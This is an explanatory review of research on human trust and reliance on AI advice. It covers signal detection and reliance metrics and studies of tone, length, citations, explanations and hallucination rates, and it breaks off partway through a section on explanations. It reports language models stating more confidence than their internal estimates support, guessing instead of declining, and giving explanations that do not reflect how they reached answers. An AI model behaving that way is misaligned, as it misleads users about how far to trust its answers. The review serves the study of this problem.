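# What human trust in AI systems rests on: presentation, stated reasoning or track record

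## What appropriate trust is and how it is measured

Research on trust in AI systems examines when people act on a system's output and whether they should. Psychologists and engineers first raised this question about autopilots, alarms and control rooms, where an operator could ignore a machine that worked or follow one that had failed. It now comes up whenever someone has to decide what to do with a machine's answer, such as a physician looking at a flagged scan, a loan officer with a credit recommendation, or a chatbot user. Some of these answers are wrong, and people often can't tell which ones by looking at them.

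People may trust an AI system's answer because it is written in confident, orderly prose, because it comes with reasons, or because the system has done well on similar questions. They may also check the answer themselves, in which case they hardly need to trust the system. Whether each of these grounds persuades people is a separate question from whether it should. An assured tone may persuade nearly everyone even when it is worthless as evidence, and readers may be unmoved by a long record of measured accuracy that is excellent evidence. To tell which grounds serve people well, researchers need a way to distinguish good trust from bad, and they have found this harder than one might expect.

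### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is usually defined as an attitude in which a person expects a system to do what they want in a situation of uncertainty and risk. This definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper *Trust in Automation*, which laid much of the groundwork for this research. Trust differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the person feels about the system.

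Trust and reliance often go together, but they need not. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A client who distrusts the adviser may still conclude that the advice is the best option available, and one who generally trusts the adviser may turn down a particular recommendation. Other attitudes also affect reliance, such as how risky the decision seems and how sure people are of their own judgement.

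Trustworthiness belongs to the system. It is the system's actual fitness for someone to rely on it in a given task, and the task matters: a model that translates French well may be hopeless at drug doses. (Whether a machine can deserve trust in the full moral sense, as a friend can, is a separate dispute.)

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way of measuring appropriate reliance. Some researchers use "demonstrated trust" to mean that people followed the advice, and some use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking what each experiment recorded, not just which term it used.

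Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches how often it is right, while discrimination is the person's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a system is right eight times in ten and a user believes exactly that, the user is perfectly calibrated but may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

### What trust can rest on

Lee and See distinguished three bases of trust in automation. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably, now and in the past. *Process* is how it works and whether that suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether a user's aims fall within that intent.

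A track record, meaning a system's observed successes and failures on a known kind of task, is fairly direct evidence of performance. Stated reasons can provide indirect evidence of the process that produced an answer. The two main forms are post-hoc explanations, which a system produces after its answer to justify it, and reasoning traces, or chains of thought, which a model writes before its answer. Either can inform a reader about process only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the answer. An unfaithful explanation may still contain a good argument, which the reader can judge on its merits, but it is not evidence of how the system works.

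Presentation is not one of the three bases, and it is not really a fourth, because presentation cues plausibly work by standing in for those three. A presentation cue is a feature of the answer or the interface, such as tone or length, that can change without making the answer more or less correct. An assured tone suggests competence, numbered steps suggest a method, and a friendly manner suggests good intentions. Lee and See wrote long before machines could produce fluent prose on any subject, when a control panel offered fewer such cues.

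Purpose is the basis for trust that AI users seem least able to use. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reported on a study of savings plans in which researchers presented one chatbot as a "bank AI" and told participants that the bank could profit from their choice. The disclosure did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence, even though a known conflict of interest is about as clear a reason for caution as purpose can provide. The investments were fictional, so participants had less to lose than a bank's real customers, which may have made them less cautious.

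Verifying an answer, unlike trusting it, means establishing that it is right by a check that does not depend on trusting the system. For example, someone can check a system's factorization of a number by multiplying the factors together. A successful check makes the system's presentation, stated reasoning and track record irrelevant for that one answer.

### The four outcomes

This paragraph considers only what people do, not their attitudes. The system's answer is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

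| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | appropriate reliance | overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | underreliance | appropriate reliance |

A well-known psychological cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own observation and judgment. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s, in research on aviation. It produces errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Raees and Papangelis connect it with a belief that the system is superior. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good, leads instead to underreliance.

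A count of accepted errors alone does not show automation bias, however, because people also accept wrong answers when they cannot tell that the answers are wrong, and sometimes accepting them is the sensible policy. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn to spot, from random errors. If all of a system's errors are random, a user does best by accepting every answer when the system is better than they are on average, and none when it is worse. They cite an example from the older automation literature in which a machine that is right 99% of the time works with a human who is right 50% of the time. Someone who always follows that machine will accept all of its errors, and each counts as overreliance in the table above, even though this person should not do anything differently.

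So the table describes an ideal for single answers. How close anyone can get to it depends on whether the wrong answers have some feature that people could recognize them by.

### Discrimination and the tendency to accept

An experimenter needs two rates to compare two interfaces: H, the share of right answers that people accept, and F, the share of wrong answers that people accept. Ideally, H is 100% and F is zero.

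Neither rate means much alone, because an interface can achieve a perfect H by making people accept everything, or an excellent F by frightening them off. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, offers a standard way to describe the relation between the two rates. It assumes that each answer gives the person some impression of how plausible it is. Right answers seem more plausible on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The person sets a threshold of plausibility and accepts any answer above it.

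Two quantities then describe the person's behaviour:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(92%) is about 1.41. The first quantity, d′ (read "d prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. When d′ is zero, the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, measures where the person's threshold for accepting an answer lies. When c is zero, the person favors neither accepting nor rejecting, and the further c falls below zero, the more readily they accept.

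Suppose people use the same AI system through two interfaces. With interface A, they accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With interface B, which might have a more confident tone or a longer explanation, they accept 92% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

For A, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. For B, it is 1.41 − 0.84, or 0.56 using unrounded values. People therefore tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well with both. The threshold c is lower with B (−1.12) than with A (−0.55), so B mainly makes people accept more answers. If users of A simply became more accepting, until they too accepted 80% of the wrong answers, the theory predicts that they would accept about 92% of the right ones, as users of B do.

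(A plain subtraction would have given another impression. H minus F is 20 points for A and only 12 for B, as if B had damaged people's judgement. Near the top of the scale the same separation between impressions produces a smaller gap in percentages, and d′ corrects for this. The correction is only as good as the assumption that impressions follow normal curves of equal width, which nobody can take for granted.)

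Which interface is better? If the AI is right with probability p, the share of answers that people judge correctly, accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones, is

p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and people judge its answers correctly more often with interface B (70.4%) than with interface A (68%). If the experimenters had chosen harder questions, so that the AI was right only half the time, people might judge 60% correctly with A and 56% with B. A would then score higher, although neither the interfaces nor people's ability to tell good answers from bad had changed.

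| How often the AI is right | Correct judgements with A | Correct judgements with B | Correct judgements if people accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| 62.5% | 65% | 65% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 68% | 70.4% | 70% |
| 90% | 76% | 84.8% | 90% |

A looks better when the AI's accuracy is below 62.5% and B looks better when it is above, so the accuracy a research team chooses for its AI can decide which interface its paper recommends. Researchers have a good deal of freedom in this choice because they select the questions, and in seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review they used a simulated AI, whose errors they could place as they liked. Real users would presumably become more accepting of an AI that is usually right, so H and F would vary somewhat with accuracy instead of staying fixed as in the table, but an experiment at a single level of accuracy cannot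 show by how much.

In the right-hand column, where the AI is right 90% of the time, people who accept everything without reading do better than the users of either interface. A study that reported only an improvement from 76% to 84.8% would be accurate, but it would leave out that the participants' own judgement still made their results worse.

All this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. B came out ahead when the AI was right 70% of the time, but A is the better interface in that case if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times the harm of rejecting a right one. The ratio is surely higher than that for a wrong drug dose, though it may be lower for a film recommendation.

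### What the person would have done alone

H and F also count a person as accepting the AI's answer when they already believed it and the AI had no influence on them. Schemmer and colleagues object that the usual rates mix such coincidences with real reliance. They also see an ethical difference between a wrong decision made because the AI's advice led a competent person to abandon the right answer and one that the person would have got wrong anyway.

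Their remedy is to ask for the person's own answer first. The person decides, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. Since the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the advice merely confirms the person's first decision, and build a two-part measure from the rest:

- *AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
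- *Self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

AI reliance and self-reliance are kept separate because averaging them could hide changes in both. An intervention that makes people more compliant, for example, will raise AI reliance and lower self-reliance.

An invented example shows how this differs from H and F. Someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions, then sees an AI's answers. Both were right on 45 questions and both were wrong on 10. Only the AI was right on 30, and only the person was right on 15. The person switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 30 and, mistakenly, on 6 of the 15. AI reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and self-reliance is 9 out of 15, also 60%. If the person keeps every answer the AI agrees with, those agreements inflate H to 84% and F to 64%.

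The person ends with 72 correct answers, compared with the 60 they would have had alone and the 75 the AI had alone. By the ordinary count, they relied on the AI too much, because 16 of their 28 final errors came from accepting its wrong answers and 12 from rejecting its right ones. But they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answers, which suggests that they relied on it too little.

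Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) start from this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They trace it to a definition that combines how often a person follows the AI with whether the person follows it on the right occasions. Their framework separates the two. The *reliance level* is the probability that a person goes with the AI when the person and the AI disagree. In the example, the person goes with the AI in 24 of 45 disagreements, so the level is 53%.

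Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information and must choose between the person's answer and the AI's in each case. Suppose that the 45 disagreements fall into two kinds that anyone could tell apart. Thirty concern unfamiliar material, where the AI is right 25 times. The other 15 concern the person's own field, where the person is right 10 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on unfamiliar material and the person elsewhere. This gives 80 correct answers out of 100 (the *benchmark*) and a reliance level of 30 out of 45, or 67%. A level of 53% is therefore under-reliance.

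The person's score of 72 is 8 below the benchmark of 80, and the framework divides this shortfall into two parts. An ideal decision-maker restricted to following the AI in 24 disagreements would choose all 24 from the unfamiliar material, where the AI is strongest, and could expect 76 correct answers. The drop from 80 to 76 is *reliance loss*, which results from following the AI too rarely, and the remaining drop to 72 is *discrimination loss*, which results from following it on the wrong occasions.

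Guo and colleagues compare losses across experiments by dividing them by the most that collaboration could have gained. The *baseline* is what the better party, here the AI, achieves alone. It is 75 and the benchmark is 80, so the possible gain is 5. Each of the two losses is 4, or 0.8 of that gain, which makes a total of 1.6. A total above 1 means that the collaboration did worse than the better party would have done alone.

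The division matters because the two losses call for different remedies. A person who follows the AI too rarely may misjudge how accurate it is, and Guo and colleagues suggest showing them its measured accuracy. That would not help someone who knows the accuracy but follows the AI in the wrong cases. That person needs better incentives, a display that highlights the relevant information, or something that makes them think before accepting the AI's advice.

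Because the framework measures losses by the decision's outcome, it also gives little weight to differences in reliance that barely affect that outcome. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every level of reliance leads to equally good results on average, so it makes no sense to call one of them inappropriate.

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as a less precise version of information already in the case and the AI's answer, so an ideal decision-maker learns nothing from it. An explanation can help real people only by making that information easier for them to use.

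Both methods require knowing what the person would have answered alone. Most experimenters find out by asking, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in steps. But someone who has just committed to an answer has already thought about the question, and will probably read the AI's answer more critically than someone who has not. Few people write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot, so reliance may look more careful in these studies than it is in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues' benchmark also requires a sound estimate of how much the available information reveals, which takes many cases to get.

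### Why questionnaires are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a system is far easier than measuring their behaviour, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected some kind of subjective rating alongside their behavioural measures. One problem is that a trust score reflects a general impression of the system, whereas appropriate reliance is judged answer by answer. Two people may both rate a system five out of seven even though one catches most of its errors and the other catches none. A higher score is also not necessarily an improvement, since it may bring people's trust closer to the system's trustworthiness or move it further away.

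Investment experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes at City, University of London, also suggest that what people say about AI advisers is a poor guide to what they do with the advice. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants first marked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they would prefer an AI adviser or a human one. They then played an investment game with real incentives, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round they chose a sum to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again.

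The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first choice towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

The average weight of advice in the first experiment was 0.43, the value for someone who starts at 200, is advised to invest 300 and settles on 243. Participants said they slightly preferred human advisers, but they gave AI advice about as much weight as human advice. The result was the same in the second experiment. In a conference abstract on the same experiments, Musso (2024) concluded that preferring a kind of adviser and using its advice appear to be independent and to have different psychological causes.

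That conclusion is a little stronger than the results. People with strong preferences did take more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred, and the average preference was mild, at 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference. A person can also prefer a human adviser without distrusting the AI. The experiments do show that someone who says they prefer human advisers will not necessarily disregard a machine's advice. In the second experiment, people's intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. Questions closely related to the behaviour therefore seem more useful than questions about AI in general.

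The Bayreuth study, also on financial choices, found that the AI influenced people more than human advisers did, in the intended direction. Henrik Guhling, one of the researchers, said that this held whether the advice was good or bad. Musso's participants received recommendations inside a game, while those in Bayreuth interacted with chatbots, which may explain some of the difference in results.

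Neither result shows that people relied on AI appropriately. Weight of advice measures only reliance, so someone who moves 43% of the way towards a recommendation gets the same score whether the recommendation is good or bad. If the Bayreuth finding is right, and AI draws people towards good and bad advice alike, H and F rise together, as they did with interface B.

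## Tone, length, citations and the mere presence of an answer

People judge whether someone knows a subject partly by how that person talks about it, and they judge text in much the same way. Statements that are easy to read tend to seem truer, confident wording persuades, and readers take length as a sign of effort. People rely on these cues most when they have little reason to think hard. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that students who expected a proposal to affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments for it, while students it would not affect responded more to the number of arguments.

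These habits work reasonably well between people because the signs are hard to fake. A surveyor who knew nothing about roofs would struggle to write ten consistent pages about one, and a client who knew more might notice. Economists who study signalling say that a sign is evidence of competence only if it is harder for incompetent people to produce than for competent people.

A language model can write ten orderly pages about a roof about as easily with invented details as with correct ones. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares such a model to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds.

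Training may make this worse. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. If these raters like long, confident explanations, the model will tend to produce them even when it lacks the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) propose this as one reason models sound more confident than they should, but they did not test it. They also did not test their other hypothesis, that a model that has already produced an answer goes on to write whatever text best fits it, much as people talk up a choice after making it.

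### Length and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well readers can tell how uncertain a model is from what it writes. They used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers with their ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence. For an exam question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false.

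Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers between 0.59 and 0.60. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows normal curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the readers. The models' internal confidence therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but their prose conveyed little of it.

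Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the exam questions. This finding depends more on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who knew roughly how well chatbots answer ordinary questions might well have guessed too high.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5 the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. They did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with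 none, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference. Longer explanations therefore had much the same effect as interface B in the earlier example.

In both experiments, people who saw exam questions also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Deferring to the model was therefore reasonable for these readers, most of whom lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better than the others at judging the model's answers.

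Length may matter differently when the reader can work through the argument. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems with answers by GPT-5. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers had reversed the conclusion but left the analysis intact, so a careful reader could find the error in the text. They then sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

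| Length of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

These estimates give a d′ of about −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. If this pattern is real, length affected how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and medium length worked best. But each group had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so the result could easily come from the particular problems that happened to get medium-length answers. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 36% to 71% for the share of wrong medium-length answers that people caught. The evidence is stronger that people accepted most of the wrong answers in the short and long groups, even though each one contradicted its own analysis.

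### Citations and human-likeness

A citation seems to offer a way to check an answer, but it can raise trust even in people who never check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a paper from the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot that used ChatGPT, and to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one, or five. Some groups got web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got unrelated pages from earlier participants' questions.

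The researchers looked for pages to cite only after the chatbot had written its answer, so even the relevant citations were not its sources and could not make it more accurate. People still trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Irrelevant citations raised trust less than relevant ones.

It is less clear whether irrelevant citations are better than none. Ding and colleagues conclude that they are, but the only direct comparison they describe is limited to answers whose citations people had inspected. Those with irrelevant citations averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that chance could easily explain. An irrelevant citation may therefore help an answer only if nobody inspects it.

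People inspected the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even though the researchers counted resting the mouse on a link as inspecting it. They reported less trust in the answers whose citations they inspected. What they saw may have lowered their trust, or they may have looked because they were already suspicious. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because people chose when to look. It also recorded only what people said about their trust, not whether they acted on the answers.

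The evidence on human-likeness is thinner. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and others as suggesting that people trust chatbots with more human-like characteristics. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, summarize the literature more cautiously, writing that a human-like manner can produce too much trust or too little, depending on what the user expected. A friendly voice or a first-person "I" doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is right, so any trust it adds will probably apply to right and wrong answers alike.

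### The mere presence of an answer

The mere availability of an answer may affect people's judgement, apart from its tone, length or citations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the others did not.

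The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the model would get them wrong. In the first experiment the model answered live. From the second onwards (1b in the table below), participants saw one of three stored answers to each question. The researchers scored only one of the 18 stored answers as acceptable, which was that the turtle is green. In the first four experiments participants chose whether to ask for the AI's answer, but in the last it appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results.

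The last three experiments also varied the stakes. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
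| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped answering "I don't know" when AI was available. Correct answers also fell by about two thirds when nothing was at stake, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments that measured this, so the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge with bad guesses. Out of every 100 questions, people got about 18 wrong with the AI that they would have got right on their own, and about 26 wrong that they would have declined to answer. Wrong answers therefore doubled, from roughly 45 to 89. In the last experiment, people with no money at stake did barely better than the 6% or so they would have scored by copying every stored answer.

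The second experiment also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or stakes, average confidence was 30 and 28% of answers were correct, so people's confidence closely matched their accuracy on average. With AI, average confidence was 76, but only 10% of answers were correct.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings suggest that people also answered more often because the AI's answer made them more confident. If only the threshold had moved, they would have felt no surer than before, but they felt much surer. Under the payment rule, a person who thinks an answer has probability p of being right can expect to gain 10 × (2p − 1) cents by giving it, which is positive whenever p is above one half. Average confidence among people with both AI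 and stakes was 74, so answering probably made sense for most of them given their beliefs, and the problem was that they believed the AI's answer.

### What money changed, and what wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The results did not support the prediction about AI. In the third experiment, where a reminder of the stakes accompanied every question, stakes raised the rate of declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it, a difference within chance. In the second experiment, where people read the payment rule only once at the start, stakes had no clear effect on declining in either group.

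Stakes made people with AI five to seven points more accurate. Where people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they also asked for it less often when there were stakes, down from 5.4 times out of six to 4.9 in the second experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the third. The stored answers were the same with and without stakes, so people must have relied more on their own knowledge or looked elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's finding that people look past surface signs when the outcome matters to them. But ten cents a question did not restore much caution. Under the payment rule, people with AI in the second experiment would have lost an average of 38 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 7 cents.

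The experiments use advice that is almost always wrong because following good advice is sensible, which makes it hard to tell whether someone who follows it has judged well or simply deferred. When the advice is bad, every answer people take from it lowers their accuracy, and the experiments show that the loss can be large. People did not recognize the bad answers as bad, even though some of them knew the right answer.

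The participants may still have been reasonable to follow the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues write that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the results, but the participants had no way of knowing that this tool was unreliable. Nobody told them the name of the model or whether their answers were right. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these models often answered correctly, and the only question all three got wrong was the hardest, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. A participant who assumed that the AI was about as good as the leading chatbots would have had decent grounds for following it.

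Such a design also cannot measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because there were hardly any right answers to accept. For the same reason, the experiments do not show how much harm AI does in ordinary use, where most of its answers may be right. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

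Every participant who had AI saw fluent, specific prose. No group saw the same wrong answers without the surrounding prose or in a hesitant tone, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the style and how much from simply having an answer.

### When a cue carries information

Some features of an answer do deserve attention. A cue is evidence to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. In odds, which compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong:

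odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

If a model sounds equally assured whether it is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should ignore the tone. If it sounds assured twice as often when it is right as when it is wrong, an assured tone doubles the odds that the answer is correct.

The presence of an answer is also a cue of this kind, because a model can decline to give one. How informative it is depends on what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, and models differ enormously in this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this behavior with factual questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly, divided by the number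 it answers wrongly, answers partially or declines to answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October version of the test with the easiest questions removed, reports a rate of 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. The two versions can't be compared exactly because the questions changed, but that change can hardly explain such a large gap.

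Suppose three models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and differ only in how often they guess at the other 30.

| Share of unknown answers that the model guesses | Wrong answers given | Chance that an answer it gives is right |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 28 | 72% |
| 51% | 15 | 82% |
| 4% | 1 | 98% |

The fact that the last model gave an answer is strong evidence that the answer is right, while an answer from the first model adds little to knowing that the model is right 70% of the time. A reader who sees one answer from each, in similar prose, cannot tell which model wrote which.

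A low rate does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly, however. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Most of the answers it gave were still right, because that 21% is a small share of the questions.

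Wording can be informative too, if it reflects the model's actual confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not answer the exam questions more accurately, because most had no better answer to replace a doubtful one.

Other cues mainly give people reason to doubt an answer. A citation to an unrelated page is one such cue. Another is an answer that contradicts its own analysis, which must contain a mistake however well it reads. People do use such signs. Among respondents to Ryser and colleagues' survey who had come across fabricated answers, 58% said they recognized them by their poor content. But people can only report the fabrications they noticed, so the survey provides little evidence of how many well-written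 ones they missed.

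## Explanations given with an answer

A careful reader has grounds to reject an answer that contradicts its own analysis. Researchers in explainable AI hope for something similar more generally, that a system required to give reasons will give visibly bad ones for its wrong answers. People could then tell good answers from bad without knowing the system's track record. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that an explanation will help the person responsible for a decision know when to trust the AI and when to be sceptical, for instance because the explanation doesn't "make sense".

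DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, according to Atf and Lewis's *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI* (2025). One of the programme's aims was for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems.

Ideally, explanations raise d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. But they may only make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect, in which longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

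### The main kinds

Some explanations highlight the parts of the input that mattered most to the system's answer. If a system classifies a product review as positive, the interface might colour the words that counted most towards that answer. For a loan application it might list income and age with a weight beside each, and for a picture it might overlay a heatmap. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made heatmaps by moving a small black square across the whole picture and recording how much the model's score for its answer changed at each position. The areas that changed the score most became the hot spots. LIME, a widely used method, does much the same for text by leaving out words.

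Other explanations consist of examples. The system shows labelled pictures that closely resemble the one it was given, or the training cases that most influenced its answer, and the user judges whether they really are similar.

Written justifications argue for the answer in prose. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues could not find an automatic method that wrote reasonable justifications for logic questions, so they wrote the justifications themselves. Chatbots now add them without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note that language models rarely give an answer alone, probably because the people who rate answers during training prefer fuller ones.

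A highlight shows which words affected the system's score, while a justification gives reasons why the answer is right. A good justification need not describe how the model reached its answer, but users easily assume that it does. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it worked.

### Matching the AI to the people

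In early experiments, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, people who had an AI's advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In an experiment with fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, people with the AI's help got 75%, and the AI alone got 87%. When the AI is that far ahead, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their score, even an explanation with no useful content.

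Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people did about equally well. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT answer.

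Explanations brought no measurable improvement on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people got 82% right alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI did alone. When highlights were added to explain the answer, they got 88%.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books for themselves. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes to discount it.

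The LSAT experiment shows that plausible reasons for wrong answers mislead people, but it can't show how often an AI's own mistakes would come with such reasons, because the researchers supplied them for every wrong option. For the correct option, one of the researchers condensed the explanation in a test preparation book to two sentences at most. For each wrong option, they wrote a supporting argument in the same tone and about as concisely.

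### Explanations from language models

Kim and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. Their 308 participants answered hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from "Theta", an invented AI that was right half the time. The responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three web pages.

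The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns are calculated from these percentages in the same way as for interfaces A and B.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
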